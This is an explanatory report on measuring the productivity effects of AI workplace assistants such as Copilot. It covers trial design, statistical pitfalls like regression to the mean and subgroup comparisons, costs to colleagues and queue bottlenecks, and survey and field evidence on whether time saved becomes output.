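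Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten meetings. They also suggest that meetings may have become more useful, so people moved work into them. The extra work could then offset the time saved on each piece of work.

The estimate for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, is less reliable than the estimate for everyone offered it. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 shows that regular use was about 36 percentage points higher in the licensed group. The gap for any use was much larger, since more than 90% of licence holders used Copilot at least once. The experiment therefore fails Andresen and Huber's check. The 3.6-hour estimate is correct only if occasional use saved no time. If occasional use saved as much as regular use, the saving per user would be about 1.4 hours. The saving for regular users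 is probably between 1.4 and 3.6 hours a week.

Average use also varied widely between firms, from 6.3% of weeks to 75%. Chance explains little of this, because individual use had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the average for a firm with only 34 licence holders would have a standard error of about 5 points. An employer therefore can't count on getting the average result. If regular users save 3.6 hours a week, the average saving per licence is about 20 minutes a week when one licence holder in ten becomes a regular user, and two and a half hours when seven in ten do.

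Microsoft makes Copilot, recruited the firms and employed three of the four researchers. The fourth was at Harvard Business School. The researchers did publish disappointing results, such as those on meetings. Random assignment and automatic records left little room for wishful thinking during the trial, but the choice of outcomes left more.

In their January 2025 paper on 56 of the firms, Dillon and colleagues measured the time people spent reading emails, which was 2.8 hours a week, and found that a licence saved 12 minutes of it, or 7%. In the May 2025 paper, they counted whole sessions in Outlook, including short gaps between emails, and the saving was 1.3 hours, or 11%. A licence also made people finish documents half a day faster in the January paper, which was statistically significant, but the gain in the May paper was only 5 hours and not significant. The later paper covers more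 firms, restricts the analysis to regular Word users and calculates uncertainty differently. All these choices are defensible, but an employer that chooses its definitions before the trial avoids suspicion that it picked the more flattering ones.

### Testing whether novices gain more than experts

Suppose the licensed and comparison groups in a trial each have 100 novices and 100 experts. Novices with the assistant do 0.40 standard deviations better than novices without it, and experts with it do 0.10 better than experts without it. The standard error of each effect is √(2/100) = 0.14, so the novices' gain is statistically significant and the experts' is not.

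Whether novices gain more depends on the difference between the two effects, which is 0.30. Its standard error is √(0.14² + 0.14²) = 0.20, so its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69. The trial's results are therefore consistent with novices gaining much more than experts or slightly less. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) makes the same point.

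Two estimates can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a statistics blog post, compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The two estimates are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they are independent and have similar standard errors, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, so the difference is about 1.1 of its own standard errors.

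The right test is a regression with an extra term for licensed novices. The coefficient of that term is the interaction, and it has its own confidence interval. Adding a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome would cut the standard error in the example from 0.20 to 0.14. The interval would then run from 0.02 to 0.58, just enough to establish a difference.

In Microsoft's experiment, Copilot cut the time to finish co-authored documents by 54 hours for workers with an above-average share of licensed colleagues and by 18 hours for the others. Only the first effect was significant, but Dillon and colleagues tested the difference between the two and correctly reported that it was not significant. In the January paper, however, they wrote that managers saved time mainly by reading fewer emails and other staff mainly by spending less time on each. The estimates don't support this contrast.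 Managers read ten fewer emails a week and other staff five fewer, but the difference of five has a standard error of about four. The difference in time per email is about 2%, with a standard error of about 3%.

In the same paper, one contrast does hold up. Non-managers replied to emails 44 minutes faster with a licence, while managers replied 6 minutes slower. The difference of 50 minutes has a standard error of about 20 minutes, and its p-value of about 0.010 narrowly passes Holm's correction for comparing the two groups on four email measures.

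Even an established difference between novices and experts may arise because one group uses the assistant more. Suppose being offered the assistant saves novices an average of 12 minutes a day and experts 6, and leads 60% of novices and 30% of experts to become regular users. The assistant then saves regular users in both groups 20 minutes a day. Since experts who use it gain as much as novices who do, the employer should find out why so few experts use it before deciding that they don't need licences.

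Whether one group gains more can also depend on the unit. If the assistant cuts a task from 100 minutes to 80 for novices and from 50 to 40 for experts, novices save twice as many minutes, but both groups save 20% of their time. The plan should state which unit will be used to compare the groups. Minutes are more useful for calculating the value of licences, and percentages for judging whether the assistant suits one group's work better.

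### Weak performers improve without help

Sorting people by past performance can also mislead organisers. Suppose they pick the lowest-scoring quarter of staff before the trial and measure them again three months later. If scores follow a bell curve, this quarter starts on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.6, their expected second score is 0.6 × 1.27 = 0.76 standard deviations below the mean. They would appear to improve by about 0.5 standard deviations without an assistant, which is more than many assistants achieve.

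This is regression to the mean. Some people in the lowest quarter are weak, but others had a bad month or difficult cases and will probably have better luck next time. For the same reason, the top quarter will fall by about 0.5 standard deviations, which can look as if the assistant were harming the best staff. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an article in an epidemiology journal, notes that the effect grows with measurement error and when researchers follow up only people chosen by their baseline score. The shift is (1 − correlation) × distance from the mean. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, found eight studies that proposed corrections, several based on this correlation.

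A comparison group corrects for regression to the mean better than a formula does. If the lowest quarter improves by 0.8 standard deviations with the assistant and 0.5 without it, the assistant's effect is 0.3. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without a comparison group, people easily mistake the whole improvement for an effect of the programme.

An organisation that has already given everyone a licence can reduce the effect of regression to the mean if it has two measurements from before the rollout, such as one from September and one from October. It can group people by their September scores and measure their improvement from October. Much of the bad luck that lowered some people's September scores will have gone by October, so it will inflate their measured improvement less.

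### Groups built from the trial's own results

If nobody measured expertise before the trial, analysts sometimes try to reconstruct it afterwards. They commonly use the comparison group to find out which characteristics, such as age, grade and tenure, go with good results. They then use those characteristics to predict how well every participant would have done without the assistant, and estimate the effect separately for people with low and high predictions. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this method can produce substantial bias, even though all the characteristics date from before the trial.

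The prediction partly fits luck in the comparison group's results, which biases the estimated effects. As an extreme case, suppose the assistant has no effect and the regression uses 100 comparison staff and 20 characteristics unrelated to performance. The regression will still seem to explain about 20% of the variation in their results, because some characteristics will correlate with the results by chance. Comparison staff with low predictions will tend to be people who had bad luck, and the lowest third will score about half a standard deviation below average. Licensed staff with low predictions will score about average, because their luck played no part in the regression. The assistant will therefore appear to help the "weakest" third by about half a standard deviation and harm the "strongest" third by the same amount.

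The bias is smaller when there are more comparison staff and fewer characteristics in the regression. The analysts can remove most of it by predicting each comparison person's result from a regression that leaves that person out. Or they can fit the regression on a random half of the comparison group, estimate the effects using the other half and the licensed staff, and average the results over many random splits. If the organisation has performance records from the previous year, it can avoid the bias by fitting the regression on those.

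Similar mistakes occur when analysts sort tasks instead of people. Lijo simulated 200 tasks that an assistant got right 80% of the time. He tested each task ten times and labelled it "reliable" if the assistant succeeded at least nine times. About 38% of the tasks passed, and their average success rate in those same tests was 93%. When he instead used half the tests to choose tasks and the other half to measure them, the average was 80%. An employer that picks the assistant's ten best tasks from a trial should test them again before promising savings.

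### Many small groups

An employer may want a separate result for each of its 12 departments, some with only a few dozen participants. Small departments will produce the most extreme results because chance affects them more. In their January paper, Dillon and colleagues found as many firms where Copilot significantly reduced meeting time as where it significantly increased it. If Copilot had no effect on meetings in any of the 56 firms, about three would still show a significant change by chance, with increases and reductions equally likely.

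*Partial pooling* deals with this by moving each department's estimate towards the overall average, and moving noisy estimates the furthest. The weight on the department's own estimate is

*T*²/(*T*² + *s*²),

where *T* is the standard deviation of the true effects between departments and *s* is the standard error of that department's estimate. Suppose the average saving is 15 minutes a day and *T* is 5 minutes. A small department reports a saving of 35 minutes with a standard error of 10, so its own estimate gets a weight of 25/125 = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 minutes. A large department reports 20 minutes with a standard error of 3. Its weight is 25/34 = 0.74, and its pooled estimate is also about 19 minutes. The two departments looked very different, but the data give no good reason to expect more from one than the other.

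The method needs enough groups to estimate how much the true effects vary. Two or three expertise groups are too few for a reliable estimate, so the method suits departments and job types better. It also assumes that the departments are broadly alike. If one consists entirely of translators and the others of accountants, the organisers should report the translators separately.

### People who do not answer

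Software logs cover nearly everyone, but some people ignore questionnaires and skip set tasks. Suppose 80% of the licensed group complete the set tasks and only 60% of the comparison group do. Random assignment made the two full groups similar, but the people who completed the tasks may differ between groups. If the licence persuaded some weaker staff to take part, they will lower the licensed group's average and hide part of the benefit.

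Lee (2005), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, found a way to calculate how much difference this could make. He was studying a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme affected who found work, and only people with jobs had a wage to compare. Applied to the set tasks, his method has three steps:

1. Work out the excess. The licensed group's response rate is 20 points higher, so 20/80 = 25% of its respondents are people who would not have taken part without a licence.
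2. Suppose these were the best performers. Remove the top 25% of the licensed group's scores and compare the average of the rest with the comparison group's average. This gives the lowest effect that fits the data.
3. Suppose they were the worst performers. Remove the bottom 25% instead. This gives the highest effect.

If the licensed respondents scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on average and the scores follow a bell curve, the bounds are −0.12 and 0.72. These include zero, so the trial cannot show whether the assistant helped. If 76% of the comparison group had completed the tasks, the excess would be only 5% and the bounds would be 0.19 and 0.41, so it is well worth reminding comparison staff to take part. In a randomised trial with the 48% and 27% response rates of the Department for Work and Pensions survey, each bound would be about 0.7 standard deviations from the simple estimate,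 which is too far to be of much use.

The bounds can be narrow even when most data are missing, provided the missing share is similar in both groups. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps trial, 54% of participants had no wage, but Lee could still bound the programme's effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the bounds were −2% and 9%. An older method, which fills in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values, gave bounds of −74% and 80%. Chance adds further uncertainty to all such bounds.

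Lee's method assumes that being offered a licence changes people's willingness to respond in only one direction. This assumption would fail if some people answered because they were grateful for a licence while others stopped answering because the assistant annoyed them. The two groups could then have equal response rates but different kinds of respondents. The organisers can check by comparing the respondents' baseline scores and expertise in the two groups. If these differ noticeably, equal response rates don't show that the respondents are comparable. The bounds also apply only to people who would have responded with or without a licence.

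### Two ways to average time saved

A claim that an assistant makes people "15% faster" can depend on how the analyst averages. Suppose a short task takes 10 minutes without the assistant and 15 with it, while a long one takes 100 minutes without it and 80 with it. The ratios of time with the assistant to time without it are 1.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.15, so by this measure the assistant makes people 15% slower. But the two tasks together take 95 minutes instead of 110, so the ratio of the means is 0.86, and by that measure the assistant makes people 14% faster.

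Lijo recommends the ratio of the means because managers usually want to know how many hours the assistant saves overall. The mean of ratios gives a two-minute email as much weight as a two-day report. In most trials, analysts can't calculate the mean of ratios because each person does each task only once, with or without the assistant. A common alternative is to regress the logarithm of the time, which estimates a typical proportional change and can also differ from the change in total hours.

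The choice of method affected the results of METR's early-2025 experiment with programmers. The headline result, calculated with logarithms, was that AI made tasks take 19% longer. Lijo reanalysed the same 246 tasks and found that AI increased total hours by 24%. Before he adjusted for the AI tasks being slightly longer by chance, the figures were 23% by the logarithmic method and 34% by total hours. In METR's later experiment, the returning programmers were 18% faster with AI by the logarithmic method and 25% faster by total hours. An analyst should name the method in the plan and next to the result.

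The analysis also has to account for each person doing several tasks. Lijo simulated a study of 16 workers who did 15 tasks each. When he treated the tasks as independent, his 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. A *jackknife*, which recalculates the result leaving out one worker at a time, raised that to 95%. For METR's experiment, the jackknife gives an interval from 0.2% faster to 42% slower, which barely includes zero. METR's own interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

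Neither average shows how many tasks the assistant improved. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so METR's data are consistent with AI having sped up only 3% of the tasks, but also with it having sped up 82%. Similarly, a trial that assigns licences at random can show that the average employee saves 11 minutes a day, but not whether most employees save about 11 minutes or a quarter of them save 44 and the rest save none.

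## From time saved to the organisation's output

Copilot costs large companies $30 per user per month, or $360 a year, according to Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*. An employee who saves 20 minutes on each of 220 working days saves 73 hours a year. If an hour of that employee's time costs the employer $50, the saving looks worth about $3,700, ten times the price of the licence.

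Microsoft makes a similar calculation for the UK's cross-government trial, saying the time saved is equivalent to 1,130 civil servants' full working years. This number comes from multiplying 20,000 licence holders by 13 days saved each, then dividing by a working year of 230 days. The calculation assumes that people who did not answer the survey saved as much time as those who did, and it counts all the time saved as useful work.

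### The sum, step by step

A time saving confirmed by a randomised trial can still fail to benefit the organisation. The employee may spend the saved time on a longer lunch or on work nobody needs, and a colleague may lose as much time correcting what the assistant wrote. Suppose the employee spends a third of the 20 minutes saved on work worth as much as their time costs, and colleagues spend three extra minutes a day checking and correcting the employee's output.

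| | Hours a year | Value at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 73 | $3,667 |
| Part used for work of equal value | 24 | $1,222 |
| After colleagues' checking and repairs | 13 | $672 |
| After paying for the licence | 6 | $312 |

The one-third and three-minute figures are invented, and each organisation has to find its own. The calculation also counts the other two-thirds of the saved time as worth nothing to the employer, which is harsh, since a less hurried employee may make fewer mistakes or stay in the job longer.

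The licence price is more useful for calculating a break-even point. At $50 an hour, a $360 annual licence costs the same as 7.2 hours of work, so it pays for itself if it yields about two minutes of useful work each working day. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), which covers a mid-2024 trial with 218 staff, similarly estimates that a mid-level employee would have to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the licence cost.

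The 13 minutes have to go to high-value work. If only a third of the saved time does, and colleagues lose three minutes a day, the employee has to save 15 minutes a day to break even, because 15/3 − 3 = 2. The average saving per licence in the UK's cross-government trial is between 9 and 26 minutes, so it could be above or below 15. A break-even calculation shows which conditions would make the purchase worthwhile, and the trial has to provide evidence that they hold.

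The licence is not the only cost. At the same hourly rate, the 90 minutes of training that HM Revenue and Customs made compulsory would add $75 per person. On its plans for smaller businesses, Microsoft also charges by usage for "advanced AI", meaning work that users hand off to the software.

Saved time turns into money only if the organisation spends less or produces more. Twenty-two call handlers who each save 20 minutes a day free up 440 minutes, about one person's shift. Because any of them can take any call, their manager can leave a vacancy unfilled. Twenty-two policy advisers on different subjects free up the same 440 minutes, but each adviser's job still needs doing, and each one's 20 minutes may be scattered between meetings. They will probably use the time for work they had been leaving undone, which was presumably less important than the work they were already doing.

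### Where the saved time goes

Surveys disagree about what people do with the time they save. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, such as accountants, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, 85% of chatbot users said they spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks.

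Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found more idle time in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how much AI had changed the time each task took, instead of asking for one overall estimate. People who had used AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8%, though about half of them saved almost no time. These users were 37.4% of the workforce, so the reduction across all workers was 1.4%.

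Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, almost zero. The share of time at work that users spent not working rose by 1.3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that workers mainly take the gains as leisure on the job.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The extra leisure seems to account for less than half of the 3.8%, and careless answers would push any correlation towards zero. Many answers may have been careless, since 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, and some of them may have typed 20 instead of 120 to report a 20% increase. The Danish figures have a different weakness, because few people like to tell a survey that they spend saved time on breaks.

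The savings are also very unequal. In *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults in the summer of 2026, 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. An employer can give new work to someone who has gained a whole day, but can do much less with the same eight hours spread over 24 people who each gain 20 minutes a week. An organisation should therefore ask the biggest savers what they do with the time before multiplying the average saving by its headcount.

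### What colleagues lose

Assistants make it easy to send colleagues work that looks polished but is unhelpful or wrong. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports a September 2025 survey of full-time American desk workers, 40% of whom believed they had received such AI-generated work, or "workslop", in the past month. They said each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work properly.

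Suppose the document would have taken the sender 91 minutes to produce without the assistant, but took 10 with it. A trial that follows only the sender records a saving of 81 minutes. The recipient then spends 111 minutes on the document, so the organisation has lost half an hour.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. These figures are consistent if only the roughly 41% of employees who received workslop bear the cost, an average of about $76 a month across all employees. If every employee bore it, the total would be about $22 million a year. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers based the $186 on recipients' time and salaries. They therefore seem to have counted all 111 minutes as a loss, although the employer would have paid the sender for 91 of them anyway.

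These are also recipients' guesses about how long the work took and whether AI wrote it. People sent each other bad documents long before 2022, and the survey has no data from that time to compare with. BetterUp sells coaching as part of the remedy, so it has an interest in the result. Its chief scientist and chief executive also wrote a follow-up article with a Stanford professor, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026). Still, 53% of respondents admitted to sending at least some such work themselves, and people gain nothing by making that up.

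Other studies find the same kind of burden but do not estimate its cost. Developers in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reported that they spent more effort reviewing colleagues' AI output, so their total workload did not fall. In the Danish survey, 4% of people who had never used a chatbot said chatbots had given them new work. Among teachers who did not use one, 10% said so, mostly because they had to deal with pupils' use of AI. Checking output and dealing with ethics or compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described.

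Small losses add up when a document has many readers. If the assistant saves a manager 10 minutes on a memo but makes the memo take 30 seconds longer to read, 30 readers lose 15 minutes in total, which is more than the manager saved.

An employer can measure these losses inside a randomised trial. It draws 200 documents at random from each group's work and asks the recipients how many minutes they spent clarifying or correcting each one, without mentioning the assistant. If recipients spend four minutes on each of the comparison group's documents and six on each of the licensed group's, the employer subtracts the two-minute difference from the time the sender saved. Recipients are still reporting their own time, but the comparison group's documents show how much clarification and correction ordinary work needs, which the workslop survey could not.

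### When the next step cannot keep up

Suppose a team of analysts drafts ten reports a week, and the one director who approves them has time for only ten. With an AI assistant, the team drafts 13. The director still approves ten, so 36 reports are waiting after 12 weeks, and a new one will wait more than three weeks for approval. The analysts are faster, but the organisation publishes the same number of reports as before. If AI-drafted reports take longer to check, it will publish fewer.

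*Queue & AI* (2026) describes this as a shift of the bottleneck from producing work to verifying it, and adds a less obvious problem. AI shortens the average task but makes a few tasks much longer, because some drafts go wrong and come back. Long tasks hold up everything behind them. For one worker whose cases arrive at random, queueing theory gives

average wait = *a* × average of (handling time)² / (2 × (1 − *u*)),

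where *a* is the number of cases arriving per minute and *u* is the share of time the worker is busy. Squaring the handling time gives the occasional very long case a large influence.

Suppose that one case arrives every hour on average and each takes 30 minutes by hand. The worker is busy half the time, and the average wait is (900/60)/(2 × 0.5) = 15 minutes, so a case takes 45 minutes from arrival to completion. With the assistant, 90% of cases take 15 minutes and 10% take two hours. The average handling time falls to 25.5 minutes, a saving of 15%. But the average squared handling time rises from 900 to 1,642.5, so the average wait rises to 24 minutes and a case takes 49 minutes from arrival to completion, even though the worker does less work.

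The result depends on how busy the worker is. If a case arrives every 33 minutes, a worker without the assistant can barely keep up, and the average case takes three hours to complete, including waiting time. With the assistant, it takes two and a quarter hours. Teams with large backlogs are therefore the most likely to benefit from a lower average handling time, and an organisation with few licences could reasonably start with them.

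Sometimes the bottleneck is outside the organisation. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) reports interviews about AI in requirements engineering, the work of deciding what software should do. The people in charge of requirements worked faster, but their teams' processes hardly changed, and customers' lack of readiness held work back more often than the tool did. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a small research team's pilot in which people produced ideas and text faster than the group could evaluate them. "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work," one participant wrote. Both are accounts from a few people, so they show how a bottleneck forms but not how common it is.

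### Earnings, hours and company results

If time savings quickly improved organisations' results, some sign of them should appear in records kept for other purposes. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Denmark's monthly records of earnings and hours, up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but the gap was just as large before the launch. The estimated average effect on users' earnings and hours after the launch was close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2%.

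The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not employ more or fewer people than other workplaces, or change their wage bills.

The paper's earlier version, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported an average time saving of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. The March 2026 update does not rule out slightly larger effects. It also reports that, in the records, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but there were too few movers to affect the average.

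These records cover earnings and hours, not output, so a firm that got 3% more work from the same staff for the same pay would look just like a firm that got no extra work. The researchers could not check whether output rose because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Their data do show that employers had not turned time savings into fewer paid hours by the end of 2024, although a business case that counts saved hours as money assumes that they will. The evidence is also limited to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

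The 9% gap in earnings is a reason for any organisation to be cautious when comparing its AI users with its non-users. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring staff, made this kind of comparison in *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (October 2026). The longer workdays might mean that AI creates work, or only that people with long days are more likely to use AI.

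Executives mostly report little effect so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues), nine in ten said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. A few months later, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, who did report gains in labour productivity. The researchers think these gains have not yet fully appeared in revenue, and describe most firms' use of AI as widespread but shallow. Executives' estimates are no more objective than their employees', and executives have their own reputations at stake in the purchase.

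### Trials that found more output

Gains tend to shrink as studies get closer to ordinary working life. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them at 20% to 60% in controlled experiments, 15% to 30% in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers compare groups that weren't randomly assigned. But some field trials have measured output directly and found that it rose. Using employers' records, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents solved 15% more problems per hour.

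Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, measured sales. They report seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024, mostly assigning customers by lot to a version of the service with generative AI or to the usual one. The effects varied widely:

| Use of AI | What the retailer did before | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | No live help at all | Sales up 16.3% |
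| Better understanding of searches, and product descriptions | Standard search software; mostly human-written text | Sales up 2% to 3% |
| Advertising | Mostly human-written text | No detectable effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' disputed payments | Mostly human work | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats | Mostly human work | Reported customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

Product returns and ratings did not get worse, so the extra sales do not seem to have come from misleading people. The largest gain came where the AI replaced nothing, and the smallest where it competed with work the firm already did well. The tools were built into the retailer's service, so the results don't show what a general assistant would do for its office staff. One researcher worked for the company and two were its consultants.

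The strongest evidence that organisation matters comes from a trial in *Mapping AI into Production*. Researchers showed a randomly chosen group from 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison group, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue. They did not want more staff, and their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower.

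The comparison firms could use AI too, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it. The revenue gains were concentrated in the top tenth of firms, so the 1.9 greatly overstates a typical firm's gain. A tax authority also cannot change its whole way of working in a week, as a startup can. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to the knowledge of a firm's own operations that staff build up by working with AI, which would also apply to larger firms. If this explanation is right, a three-month trial will miss most of the benefit.

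### Testing a change in how people work

A trial that gives licences to scattered individuals is a poor way to find gains of this kind. Suppose a benefits office licenses half of its caseworkers for three months. It can't abolish its minute-taking rota, because half the staff still need it. It can't promise the public faster decisions or redesign its forms, and it won't rearrange its approval process around software it may lose when the trial ends. Licence holders can speed up only the parts of the job they control. This fits Microsoft's 66-firm experiment, in which time spent on email fell but time in meetings did not.

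The same design also misses losses. Besides the spillover between colleagues, directors or customers outside the trial may do some of the extra checking, and no one records it.

An organisation with enough teams can randomise changes in working practice as well as licences. One group of teams carries on as before, a second gets licences, and a third gets licences and a new process, such as one approval instead of two. A fourth should get the new process without licences, because removing an unnecessary approval would speed up any team, and evaluators would otherwise attribute that gain to the assistant.

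### Output an organisation can record

Many organisations already keep better records of output than any questionnaire could supply:

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | Per paid hour, separately for easy and hard cases | Staff may close the easy ones first |
| Cycle time | From a case's arrival to its final closure, including waiting | The slowest cases are still open when the trial ends |
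| Rework | Share of cases that someone reopens, returns or corrects within, say, 60 days | Appeals may take longer than that to arrive |
| Backlog | Open cases at the end of each week, with the number of new arrivals | It also falls when demand falls |
| Spending | Overtime, agency staff and contractors | Managers may cut these for other reasons |

Evaluators can check these measures against one another. When a backlog is steady, the number of open cases equals the number arriving per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each one takes. If 200 cases arrive every week and 600 are open, the average case takes three weeks. A team that says it has cut this to two weeks should have about 400 open cases once the backlog is steady again. If it still has 600, it has probably been finishing the easy cases quickly and leaving the others.

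Output records from a small trial can rarely show whether saved time became extra output, because the expected effect is small. Twenty minutes is 4.5% of a 7.4-hour day, so even if every saved minute became output, output would rise by less than 5%. Suppose that teams' output has a standard deviation of 15% of the average, and that the correlation between a team's output before and during the trial is 0.7. A trial with 20 teams in each group could then usually detect only a rise of about 9% or more. Detecting a rise of 4.5% would take about 90 teams in each group. An organisation that finds no change in cases closed should therefore publish the confidence interval, which may include both no gain and the full 4.5%.

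Some jobs have no such records. A policy adviser, lawyer or researcher produces a few pieces of work that differ from one another, and the value of each may not be clear for years. Counting briefings would be misleading, because an assistant makes it easier to write more of them.

Managers' impressions can't establish whether the time individuals save raises the organisation's output. In the Australian Treasury's trial, 49% of the participants who answered agreed that Copilot had made them faster. Of the 49 managers who replied, 80% saw no change in how promptly their teams delivered work and 59% saw no change in efficiency. The gains may have gone no further than the individual, but hardly anyone would notice a 4.5% change in a colleague's work. Unlicensed colleagues at the Department for Business and Trade also saw no improvement, which is inconclusive for the same reason.

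For these jobs, an organisation can record how many drafts a paper goes through before approval, whether it meets its deadline and how long its recipients spend on it. Experts can also mark a sample of papers blind for quality. These measures cover only part of the adviser's output, and none of them converts into dollars, so the employer has to judge whether getting a paper a day earlier is worth the price of the licence.
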